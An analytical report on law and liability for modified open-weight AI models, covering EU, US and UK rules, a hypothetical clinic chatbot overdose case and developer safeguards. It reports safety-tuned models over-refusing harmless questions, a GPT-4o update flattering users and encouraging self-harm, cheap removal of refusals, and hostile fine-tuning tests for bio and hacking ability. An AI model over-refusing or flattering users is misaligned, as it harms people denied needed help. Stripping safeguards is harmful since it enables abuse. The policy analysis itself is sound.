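The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contains an offence aimed at AI tools made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a tool, and carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

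The word "adapting" extends the British offence to modifiers. Someone who fine-tunes a general image model on abusive material commits the offence even if the work takes only an hour on one graphics card and nobody ever uses the result. The definition includes electronic information as well as programs, so a small file of extra weights should count, a point the EU's new ban leaves open. The offence also covers people who never changed the weights, including anyone who downloads the model and keeps it.

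The offence can apply only to conduct after the provision comes into force. Offences in British criminal justice acts often take effect months after the act passes, so the commencement date matters as much as the text.

The offence depends on what the tool was made or adapted to do. It does not cover a general image model that can produce illegal pictures but that nobody adapted for that purpose, and it might not cover a model whose maker removed every filter without aiming at children. To prove the purpose, prosecutors would probably rely on training data, the model's name, sample images and messages between users. The maker of a tool for undressing adults in pictures could deny that it was meant for images of children, although using it on a picture of a child would be a crime under older law.

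A ban on possession could also make it a crime to test whether a modified model can make abuse images, and in November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised bodies do this testing. Outsiders face no comparable obstacle when checking whether RealSafe-R1 refuses harmless questions.

### Service, size and purpose

The rules in the three countries start from different facts, so the same modifier can face heavy duties in one and none in another.

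| Rule | What triggers it | R1-Safe's weights, as uploaded | A public chatbot on R1-Safe | Abliteration's version of GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | Offering generated content to the mainland public | Probably not covered | The operator answers | Covered only if offered there |
| California and New York | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Almost certainly not covered |
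| Illinois | The same threshold, with looser wording in the Senate's text | Not covered | Not covered | Unlikely |
| US consumer protection law | Misleading or unfair business conduct | Possible, if marketed to Americans with false claims | Possible, on the same terms | Possible as unfairness; hard to prove |
| Britain's offence | Making, adapting, holding or supplying a tool for child abuse images | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered; it produces only text |

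Basing duties on who provides a service is practical because an operator is usually easy to find and can change what it offers. It also covers accidents. If fine-tuning removed some of the refusals from a Chinese hospital's public chatbot, the hospital would be responsible for the output even if it had not noticed the change. But a modifier can publish the modified model's files and leave the duties to whoever deploys them.

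A size test works well for making a few rich companies disclose how they manage extreme risks, which was the American states' aim. It fails almost completely as a test for modifiers, for the same reason the EU's one-third rule does.

Of the three triggers, only purpose applies directly to the modifier at any scale, without requiring a service or a victim. It works for child abuse images because a tool built to make them has almost no lawful use. A model for offensive hacking does have lawful uses, such as security testing, which Abliteration advertises alongside attacks. A British-style offence for such models would have to distinguish lawful from unlawful uses, perhaps by requiring sellers to check who their customers are.

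## Who pays when a modified model causes harm

Fines and bans don't compensate people a modified model has already injured. They usually have to sue, and the result can depend on who made which changes to the model.

In a hypothetical case, a university and a company download an open-weight model, retrain it to refuse more requests and release it as a "safer" model. A software supplier builds it into a chatbot, which a clinic offers to patients. A patient writes that she has taken 24 paracetamol tablets in a day for toothache and asks what to do. The chatbot refuses to discuss overdoses. She feels fine, goes to bed and misses the hours in which the antidote works best. In a second version, the chatbot tells her that the dose is harmless. In both versions, she suffers lasting liver damage.

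### What the patient has to prove

The patient can bring two main kinds of claim. In negligence, she has to show that somebody owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused her injury. In strict product liability, she has to show that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

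Documents can make carelessness fairly easy to show. If the university's tests had found that the model refused most harmless questions, as the smaller RealSafe-R1 did, recommending it for patients would look careless. If the university never tested for over-refusal, her lawyer could point out that XSTest costs almost nothing to run. The university might reply that it released the model for research and owed no duty to patients of a clinic it had never heard of.

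To prove causation, the patient must connect the defect or the careless act to the chatbot's answer, and the answer to her injury. For the second link, she must persuade the court that she would have gone to hospital if the chatbot had told her to, which is an ordinary question of evidence. The first link is much harder to prove when several parties have altered the same weights.

Suppose experts put her question to each version of the model many times. The original mishandles it 2 percent of the time, the retrained version 4 percent, and the version that the supplier compressed for its own servers 5 percent. If hₖ is the failure rate after step k and hₙ the final rate, the share of failures that step k added is

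(hₖ − hₖ₋₁) ÷ hₙ.

Retraining added 40 percent of the failures, (4 − 2) ÷ 5, and compression added 20 percent. The other 40 percent were already in the original model. If the patient has to show that one party's work more likely than not caused her bad answer, she loses against all three because no party's share exceeds 50 percent, even though together they account for every failure.

In a real case, the shares would be harder to work out because they depend on the order of the changes. Compression can undo light retraining, as it apparently did with Perplexity's R1 1776. The experts would also need the exact files and settings that the clinic's chatbot used that night. With 1,000 runs on each version, they could tell a 2 percent rate from a 4 percent rate, but they would need about 3,300 runs on each to tell 4 percent from 5 percent.

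### When a model is a product in the EU

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the EU market, or first go into use there, after 8 December 2026. R1 and R1-Safe came out in 2025, so the 1985 law still applies to them. A chatbot built on R1-Safe and launched in the EU in 2027 would be a new product, so the directive would cover it.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes software a product. According to the preamble in the Council's pre-publication text, this includes AI systems, whether customers install them or use them through the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information and "the mere source code of software" don't count as products.

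The clinic's supplier could try to use that exclusion. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim by a reader of an Austrian newspaper that had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The supplier could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer about paracetamol is also just wrong information. The patient could reply, with good reason, that the chatbot is the product and the answer is what it does when it runs. The preamble supports this reply by describing software as able to cause damage "through its execution".

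A file of weights on its own is a harder case, because it does nothing until a program loads it. But a "component" can be any intangible item that a manufacturer integrates into a product, so the weights should count as a component, at least once they are in the clinic's chatbot.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data that they don't use for work. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination aren't enough by themselves. The patient's liver damage qualifies. If R1-Safe refused to answer someone's question about Taiwan, that person would have no claim, and neither would a job applicant whose CV a modified recruitment tool rejected.

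A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how the manufacturer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and who those people are. Calling a model "safe" probably raises the level of safety the public can expect. Refusing to answer can be a defect too, since patients can reasonably expect a clinic's chatbot to send them to a doctor after an overdose. A disclaimer that the chatbot doesn't give medical advice wouldn't by itself rule out a defect, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

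### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

In the European Union, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If product safety law sets no threshold for substantial modification of that product, a change must meet two conditions to qualify. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or raise the level of risk.

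This test doesn't depend on compute, so a modifier far below the AI Act's one-third threshold can still be a manufacturer when somebody gets hurt. Removing refusals would often meet the test. Adding refusals can meet it too, for example if the modified model fails to tell a patient to go to hospital when the original would have.

A modifier could use the word "foresee" to argue that DeepSeek had foreseen the change, because DeepSeek acknowledged that further fine-tuning could compromise R1's protections. This argument seems weak, because a general warning isn't an assessment of a particular modification.

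The word "control" is a bigger problem. A third party's modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and the MIT licence authorises every modification in advance. Read literally, this would put every modification of R1 within DeepSeek's control, and DeepSeek could be liable for defects it had never seen. The preamble points the other way on the related question of third-party components, since a manufacturer doesn't consent to one merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. But a licence that expressly permits changes goes further. A court would probably still require consent to the particular change, but the text doesn't settle this.

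The modifier gains little from this argument, because the general definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. A company that supplied only chips and money to a joint project could therefore be liable for the whole model if its name is on the release.

A derivative's name can also expose the original developer to liability. The preamble extends the rule to anyone who authorises a third party to use their name in this way. Huawei and Zhejiang University apparently chose the name DeepSeek-R1-Safe themselves, so DeepSeek should not be liable on this ground. But Meta requires modifiers to begin a derivative's name with "Llama", so injured people could argue that Meta has presented itself as the manufacturer. Meta could answer that the phrase "Built with Llama" shows users that someone else made the derivative.

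A modifier has a special defence if it can prove that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. The defence is easy to apply to a refurbished washing machine with a new motor and an old, faulty door. It is harder to apply to a model, because fine-tuning changes nearly every weight. The modifier would have to argue that a behaviour can count as a "part", and show that the original model fails on the same question just as often. Putting the modification in a separate adapter file, or in a filter in front of the model, would make the defence easier. Modifiers now have a good reason to keep a copy of the original model and test both versions before release.

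Product liability under the directive applies directly to whoever modifies a model, while a business that only uses somebody else's finished chatbot isn't its manufacturer. Gomes's table of threats and remedies, which assigns this liability to those who deploy modified models, is therefore incomplete.

### Free models and commercial activity

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Releases by non-profit organisations are normally exempt, and putting the software on an open repository doesn't remove the exemption. Software loses the exemption if the supplier charges for it or collects users' personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

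If the university retrained the model alone and gave it away, it would probably be exempt, but a company that released the same model to sell servers or cloud services probably would not. If they released it together, the university might be exempt and the company liable, though a court could also find that the university had joined in the company's commercial activity.

Public funding doesn't guarantee an exemption. The preamble treats products made for a publicly funded service as commercial, so a university that built the model for a public hospital's patient line could be liable even if it charged nothing.

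The model must also be free and open-source. The preamble describes software whose makers openly share the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Weights without training data or training code may not fit that description. A release with no stated licence, like the R1-Safe repository, is even less likely to fit.

Despite the exemption, the patient could recover damages from the clinic's supplier for the university's mistake, because a manufacturer that builds a free component into a commercial product is liable for the component's defects. The directive gives the supplier no claim against the university, since its right of recourse covers only others who are liable under the same rules.

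A small software company can get similar protection by contract. If a manufacturer builds the company's software into a product and agrees not to recover its losses from the company, the directive makes that promise binding. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, note that the German and Slovak bills left this rule out. The German government considered the rule unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such promises.

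### Help with proof

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the European Union has made this easier. Once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which in the clinic case would include the chat logs, the exact version of the model and the test results. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

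The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A chatbot's claim that 24 paracetamol tablets are harmless might count as an obvious malfunction. A refusal is less clearly a malfunction, because models are supposed to refuse some questions.

A further presumption applies to complicated products. If proof is excessively difficult despite the disclosure, she only needs to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with test results.

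None of them identifies which modifier introduced the defect. The directive addresses this through joint liability. The supplier, as the manufacturer of the finished chatbot, is liable for the components it chose to include, and when several parties are liable for the same damage, each owes the patient the full amount. She can therefore recover everything from the supplier without taking part in the dispute over the 40, 40 and 20 percent shares.

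Neither a contract term nor someone else's wrongdoing can reduce what the patient receives. If a hacker exploited a weakness that made the chatbot defective, the manufacturer would still owe the full amount. A manufacturer can avoid liability if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That would rarely help with over-refusal, because a few hundred test questions can reveal it.

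Another defence covers defects that result from "compliance of the product with legal requirements". If R1-Safe refused to explain how to treat tear gas injuries because the question mentioned a protest, Huawei might argue that Chinese rules required the caution. The directive doesn't specify whose law counts, but a European court would be unlikely to let a foreign censorship rule defeat an injured person's claim.

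Anonymous modifiers remain a problem. If the patient can't identify a liable business in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one. The distributor becomes liable if it doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month. This rule also covers some online marketplaces, but only those where consumers make contracts with traders and the average consumer would think the marketplace was the seller, conditions that free downloads from Hugging Face don't easily meet.

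The patient has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Claims usually expire ten years after the product reached the market, and a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

### How far the member states have got

EU countries have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. As of September, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve others had drafts and seven had taken early steps, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) of the law firm Reed Smith. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too, publishing its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland still had no published draft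 on 4 December, although its government expected to meet the deadline.

A patient in a country that is late in implementing the directive generally can't enforce it against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as they can, and the patient may have a claim against the state for the delay.

The national versions also differ. Lanphear and colleagues report that the Finnish and Swedish drafts dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which could make the presumption easier to get. They doubt that the directive allows this. Finland also continues to reject the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. According to Freeman and colleagues, Denmark's draft makes distributors liable for damage unless they can show they weren't at fault, even when the negligence happened further up the supply chain.

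Under the German law, courts can order disclosure from defendants and from third parties, including software suppliers. A patient who sued only the chatbot's supplier could therefore ask for the university's training data and test results. However, third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and if they disclose nothing, the product is not presumed defective. A German court would also struggle to enforce such an order against a university in China.

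National law still governs negligence claims. The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook, but the Act doesn't provide compensation for injured people.

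Italy has acted alone with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets anyone harmed by an AI system seek disclosure of evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation, and sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. The decree also makes it a crime to alter a high-risk AI system unlawfully if this endangers life or safety. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October that strict liability should cover software and AI, but its final report is not expected until late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

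### American rules on altered products

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts developed much of it in cases about machines. Three of its doctrines fit modified models fairly well.

The doctrine of substantial alteration protects the original manufacturer when somebody else's change caused the injury. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), a teenager hurt his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the defect the employer had created. Removing a model's refusals is very similar to cutting that hole, so the original developer would cite this case first.

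The protection has limits. In Liriano v. Hobart (1998), which involved a meat grinder whose guard somebody had removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may have a duty to warn about the danger of such a change even when the change defeats a claim about the machine's design. DeepSeek's warning about fine-tuning reached modifiers, but patients would never see it. Some states also hold manufacturers responsible for alterations they could have foreseen. Developers who publish weights and invite people to modify them would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen modification.

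The component-part rule covers suppliers whose product is built into someone else's. A supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially helped integrate the component and the integration made the finished product defective. In Zaza v. Marquess & Nell (1996), a worker was burned by a coffee-decaffeinating system that lacked safety devices. New Jersey's highest court ruled for the company that had made one of the system's tanks to another firm's specifications. By this reasoning, a developer has a strong defence if it only publishes weights, and a weaker one if it sends engineers to help a clinic install them.

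A company can also be liable for a product it didn't make if its name is on the product. In Rublee v. Carrier (2018), a shipyard worker had used asbestos insulation that a Pfizer subsidiary made and sold in bags showing Pfizer's name. Washington State's highest court let the claim against Pfizer go to a jury to decide whether ordinary buyers would have thought Pfizer was the manufacturer. A company that announces a model trained by a university could face the same question.

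### Whether an AI model is a product in an American court

These doctrines apply only if the model is a product, and American courts haven't settled that. Older cases distinguish products from ideas. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia, and a federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher.

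The most useful recent ruling for modified models came in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case brought by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. Under the same test that applies to makers of physical parts such as tanks and valves, the judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component manufacturer, because it had allegedly taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app.

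This early ruling decided only whether the claims could proceed, and it doesn't bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested the theory. The ruling is also hard to apply to the clinic case. A refusal looks like a design defect because the retraining produced it, but a wrong statement about a dose is closer to the errors in the mushroom book.

Two Senate bills from 2025 take opposite approaches to liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make AI systems products under federal law and treat a deployer that substantially modifies one as its developer. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would shield developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish certain documentation. It would give less protection to the makers of a chatbot that talks directly to patients.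 Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027, when its current term ends.

Garcia concerned a company's own chatbot, not a model altered by an unconnected third party. San Francisco's city attorney brought a closer case in August 2024, against the operators of 16 websites that undress people in photographs. Such sites commonly run on adapted open image models. But the suit seeks penalties and the closure of the sites, not compensation for victims, and it targets the operators rather than the people who adapted the models, who may be unknown.

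### The clinic case under both systems

In this example, the supplier launches the chatbot in Germany or an American state in spring 2027, and an American court would treat it as a product.

| What happened | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The university and company retrained the model as a commercial project, and this caused the refusal | Supplier, university and company each liable for the full amount | Supplier liable; university and company liable if the retrained model was itself defective; original developer probably protected |
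| The university retrained it alone and gave it away | Supplier pays; university exempt | Supplier liable; university probably not a commercial seller, so the patient must prove negligence |
| The original model already gave the harmful answer | Supplier liable; original developer liable if it released the model commercially; modifier must prove the unaffected-part defence | Supplier liable; original developer can't blame an alteration that didn't cause the injury |
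| The clinic fine-tuned the chatbot on its own records and caused the refusal | Clinic liable as manufacturer if the change was substantial; earlier parties can argue that the defect arose later | Clinic liable if negligent; earlier parties rely on substantial alteration |

The table covers cases where the cause is known. When it isn't, the European patient is much better off, because she can sue the supplier for the whole product and leave the others to argue over who caused the defect. An American patient can also sue the supplier in strict liability, but if the supplier has gone bankrupt, she would have to prove which of the others caused the defect. In many states, each defendant would then pay only its own share.

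Whether a modified model is released commercially affects who pays in both the EU and the United States. In the EU, if a university releases the model for free, the cost shifts to the supplier, which should make the supplier test the model before using it. In the United States, strict liability covers those in the business of selling or distributing products, so it probably doesn't cover a university that gives a model away. A state university may also be immune from some claims.

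The clinic may owe nothing under product liability if it only used the supplier's chatbot. European patients would then rely on national medical law, and American courts generally treat hospitals as providers of services. The clinic could still be negligent if it let patients use the chatbot without checking how it handled an overdose.

Williams and colleagues write that one alternative to regulating modifiers directly is to clarify how tort law applies to them, but they warn that this may not be enough. The clinic case supports this view, because liability gives a supplier with assets and insurance a strong reason to test what it downloads but does little about an anonymous uploader.

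## What the original developer can control and should answer for

In the clinic example, 40 percent of the chatbot's failures were in the model before the university or the supplier worked on it, and only the original developer could have prevented them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has little influence over what other people do with them. Its share of responsibility therefore depends mostly on what it did before publication.

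### Testing the model as an attacker would change it

Ordinary safety tests cover the model as the developer releases it, but a determined attacker will retrain it first. OpenAI therefore tried to make its open-weight model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as possible before releasing it in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), researchers gave the model a web browser and used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks related to creating biological threats. They also trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a computer system to find hidden text.

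A test like this estimates

H(B) = the greatest harmful ability that anyone can get from the weights by spending B or less on modifying them.

Refusals hardly affect H because they are so easy to remove. OpenAI released gpt-oss after a retrained version performed worse than o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk.

That result holds only for the methods and budget OpenAI used, and the weights stay online while other people's methods improve. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. OpenAI also tested only two of the three dangers it tracks, leaving out AI that improves itself, and it judged its own results.

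Before releasing its open-weight Inkling models in 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines ran a hostile fine-tuning study and gave four outside organisations early access, as it explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous skills in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another, Apollo Research, looked for deception and sabotage.

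The company asked whether releasing Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and concluded that it probably wouldn't. The question is sensible for one release, but risk can accumulate if every developer asks it in turn. Suppose each of ten successive releases is 4 percent more dangerous than the best model already public, which a tester might well call immaterial. The tenth is then 48 percent more dangerous than the best model that was public before the first.

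### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can lower H by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole fields, such as the biology relevant to weapons, can leave gaps in a model's knowledge that a little fine-tuning doesn't fill. One team did this using less than 1 percent as much compute as it then used for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering has worked less well on narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. It isn't clear whether filtering can remove the hacking knowledge that attackers use while keeping what defenders need.

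Filtering also gives every user a model with the same gaps, so a vaccine laboratory loses the same knowledge as a terrorist. A developer that wanted versions with different gaps would have to train each one from scratch. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method called GRAM, which researchers at the software company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

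GRAM adds small modules beside the large core module in each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core module, and E₂ to E_N are the sensitive ones. Each m is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off.

In the main experiment, the model had 800 million weights, and the sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Training on virology text always updated the virology module but updated the core only half the time. Training on ordinary text always updated the core, and a fifth of the time a randomly chosen sensitive module was also switched on, so that the core would work with or without it. Deleting the virology module after training removes much of the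 model's knowledge of virology.

Roland and colleagues measured each model's knowledge by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through its training. GRAM roughly matched filtering on this measure, and producing five versions took about a fifth of the compute that filtering used. When the team retrained the models on about half a million words and pieces of words from a removed subject, GRAM resisted relearning the subject about as well as filtering. The same retraining mostly reversed the effect of an "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after training.

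GRAM did best when the data was messy. With only half of the training text labelled, it scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for filtering, which let the unlabelled half through. A score of 0.60 is still far from showing no knowledge of those subjects, though part of it reflects general language skill. The team didn't test whether the models could help someone carry out a dangerous task.

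A developer could delete the sensitive modules from an open-weight model before publishing it. Roland and colleagues mention this in one sentence but didn't try it on a real release. Their largest model had 5 billion weights, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion, and they don't know how well the separation survives later safety training. A better-funded attacker could restore some of the deleted knowledge. On its research blog, Anthropic calls the work preliminary and says it hasn't applied the method to its production models.

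### Releasing in stages

Thinking Machines recommends widening access in stages. A developer can first offer the model through its own monitored service, then let customers fine-tune it there, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before publishing the weights, the developer can still correct mistakes. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version after outside testers found the problem.

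Staging a release gains only limited time, because other developers may publish something similar. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. A delay of a few months can still help if defenders use it to fix their systems, but they need access to do so, and some attackers will get access too.

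### Telling modifiers what they need to know

Modifiers can avoid some accidents if the original developer explains how it trained the model to refuse, which tests it used and which changes are risky. Williams and colleagues recommend this and clear version numbers. DeepSeek did part of this by publishing R1's test results and a warning about fine-tuning. But two teams that studied its distilled models disagreed about which models DeepSeek had built them from, and a line of documentation would have settled the question.

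A detailed account of safety training can help people undo it, but this matters less than it seems to for open-weight models, because people already strip their safeguards in minutes without such an account. A developer could still withhold the dangerous test questions.

Williams and colleagues also want developers to let modifiers report incidents. There is little evidence about how well this works for open-weight models. If someone reported that R1-Safe gives bad medical advice, DeepSeek might test R1 for the same fault, warn other modifiers and train its next model differently. But DeepSeek couldn't repair R1-Safe, and it might struggle to find who could, since the repository lists no contact.

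None of these measures affects copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can delete the model's page, publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but anyone who prefers the old version can keep it and share it.

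### Three ways to divide the duties

Lawmakers have three broad options, according to Williams and colleagues. They can regulate modifiers directly, regulate original developers, or pass no new rules and instead clarify liability law and issue guidance.

Direct duties could require modifiers to register, test the model, update its documentation, restore damaged safeguards and report incidents. A regulator could then act against the person who made a dangerous change, and well-meaning modifiers would know what they had to do. But there are thousands of modifiers, from hobbyists to multinationals. Small firms would feel the cost most, some people would ignore the rules, and a modifier may know too little about the original model to spot a danger.

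Original developers are fewer and richer than the third parties who modify their models, and many already take some precautions. The law could make them test for risky modifications, vet customers, limit fine-tuning and leave a safety margin for changes they expect. But developers might respond by forbidding useful changes, and the regulator still couldn't act against the modifier. A company might even set up a subsidiary to do retraining that the law forbids the parent. Williams and colleagues also concede that many of these duties are impractical for open models. For example, DeepSeek can't vet someone who downloads a copy of R1 that a third party has posted.

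Clearer liability law would keep regulation narrow and could cover dangers that rule-writers did not foresee. However, it applies only after someone has been harmed, and injured people struggle to prove what went wrong. Guidance is quick to issue but easy to ignore.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, and duties on original developers wherever lawmakers regulate them. They also recommend that governments monitor harm from modified models and add duties for modifiers if guidance and developer duties prove insufficient. The modifier duties would apply only if the law already covered the original model, and if the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to think the change created an unacceptable risk. The modifier would have to register, then show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that it had dealt with the risk.

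This is a much better test than compute because it would catch someone who spent 20 cents removing a model's refusals. Waiting for proof of harm is harder to defend, because a government could wait a long time. Williams and colleagues themselves found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is so hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. For images, the evidence is already strong. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

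For open-weight models, the original developer's duties are limited to what it can do before release, which makes duties on modifiers more urgent than the recommended order suggests.

### Who certifies a modified aircraft

Other industries have dealt with altered products for decades. Williams and colleagues compare several, and the rules differ in whom they burden.

| Product | Who must act | What they must do | Possible counterpart for open-weight models |
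|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The maker of a generic copy, or the licence holder that changes its own drug | Show that the copy is equivalent; get approval for major changes | The modifier shows that the new model passes the original's safety tests |
| Aircraft | Whoever makes the change | Get a certificate for the change and its effect on the whole aircraft | The modifier tests the whole model again, not only the part it meant to change |
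| Chemicals that can make explosives | The supplier | Check the buyer's purpose; report suspicious purchases | The original developer vets people before they download |
| Food | Every business in the chain | Record who supplied an ingredient and who bought it | Each modifier records the parent model and the changes |

Aviation has the clearest rule. Nobody in the United States or the EU can use an aircraft commercially until its design has a type certificate. If a company wants to fit new wingtips to another manufacturer's aircraft, that company, not the original manufacturer, must obtain a supplemental type certificate. It tests the wingtips and documents how they affect the aircraft's performance and safety. The aviation authority (the FAA in the United States or EASA in the EU) decides whether the altered aircraft is airworthy. Minor changes get lighter treatment, and a fundamental redesign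 may need a new type certificate.

Under a similar rule, Huawei and Zhejiang University, not DeepSeek, would have had to apply for approval of R1-Safe. They would have had to show how the new refusals affected the rest of the model and report the over-refusal figure, which they haven't published.

The rule depends on having an approved original design and on aircraft being few, large and easy to inspect. R1 has no type certificate, so no authority has an approved version to compare R1-Safe with, and anyone can run a small modified model at home. A certificate could work for models inside medical devices or other products that regulators already check, but an anonymous uploader would not apply for one.

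The chemicals rule puts the burden on the supplier, which works because each buyer has to return to a supplier for more. This doesn't hold for model weights, because one buyer can supply copies to everyone else. The food rule is the easiest to borrow, since recording the parent model and a list of changes takes a modifier almost no effort.

### California's vetoed bill

*Senate Bill No. 1047*, which the California Legislature passed in 2024, would have made original developers answer for most modified versions of their models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned one of these models became the developer of the result only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer kept its duties for the modified version.

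The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains the bill this way in *Guide to SB 1047*, and the legislature almost certainly meant the same. But the text defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy retrained with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy that somebody fine-tuned for 20 cents. A separate clause covers changes that involve no fine-tuning, so a copy would count if Abliteration.ai's method had removed its refusals. Courts never had to resolve this.

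The original developer would have had to take "reasonable care" that neither the model nor its derivatives caused or enabled a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would not have been liable for everything a derivative did. Before training, it would have had to explain how it would test for the effects of later modifications, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a violation led to death or injury, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 percent for later violations.

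Two of the bill's provisions fit open-weight models surprisingly well. The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled, so it didn't demand the impossible. It also voided contracts that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the model, so an indemnity like Meta's would not have covered the violation.

The bill would not have covered R1, and California's present law does not cover it either. If the bill had covered R1, DeepSeek would have kept its duties for R1-Safe, because the 1,000 chips that Huawei used would have needed almost ten years to reach 3 × 10²⁵ operations at the speed assumed earlier for the EU rule.

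Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection, in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Neither objection was about derivatives. SB 53, which California passed a year later, kept the 10²⁶ threshold he had criticised and dropped the rule that made original developers answer for other people's changes.

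### The letters of July 2026

The argument returned in July 2026, after reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) made the case for open weights. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 signatories. Nvidia and Meta were among the first to sign, and Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

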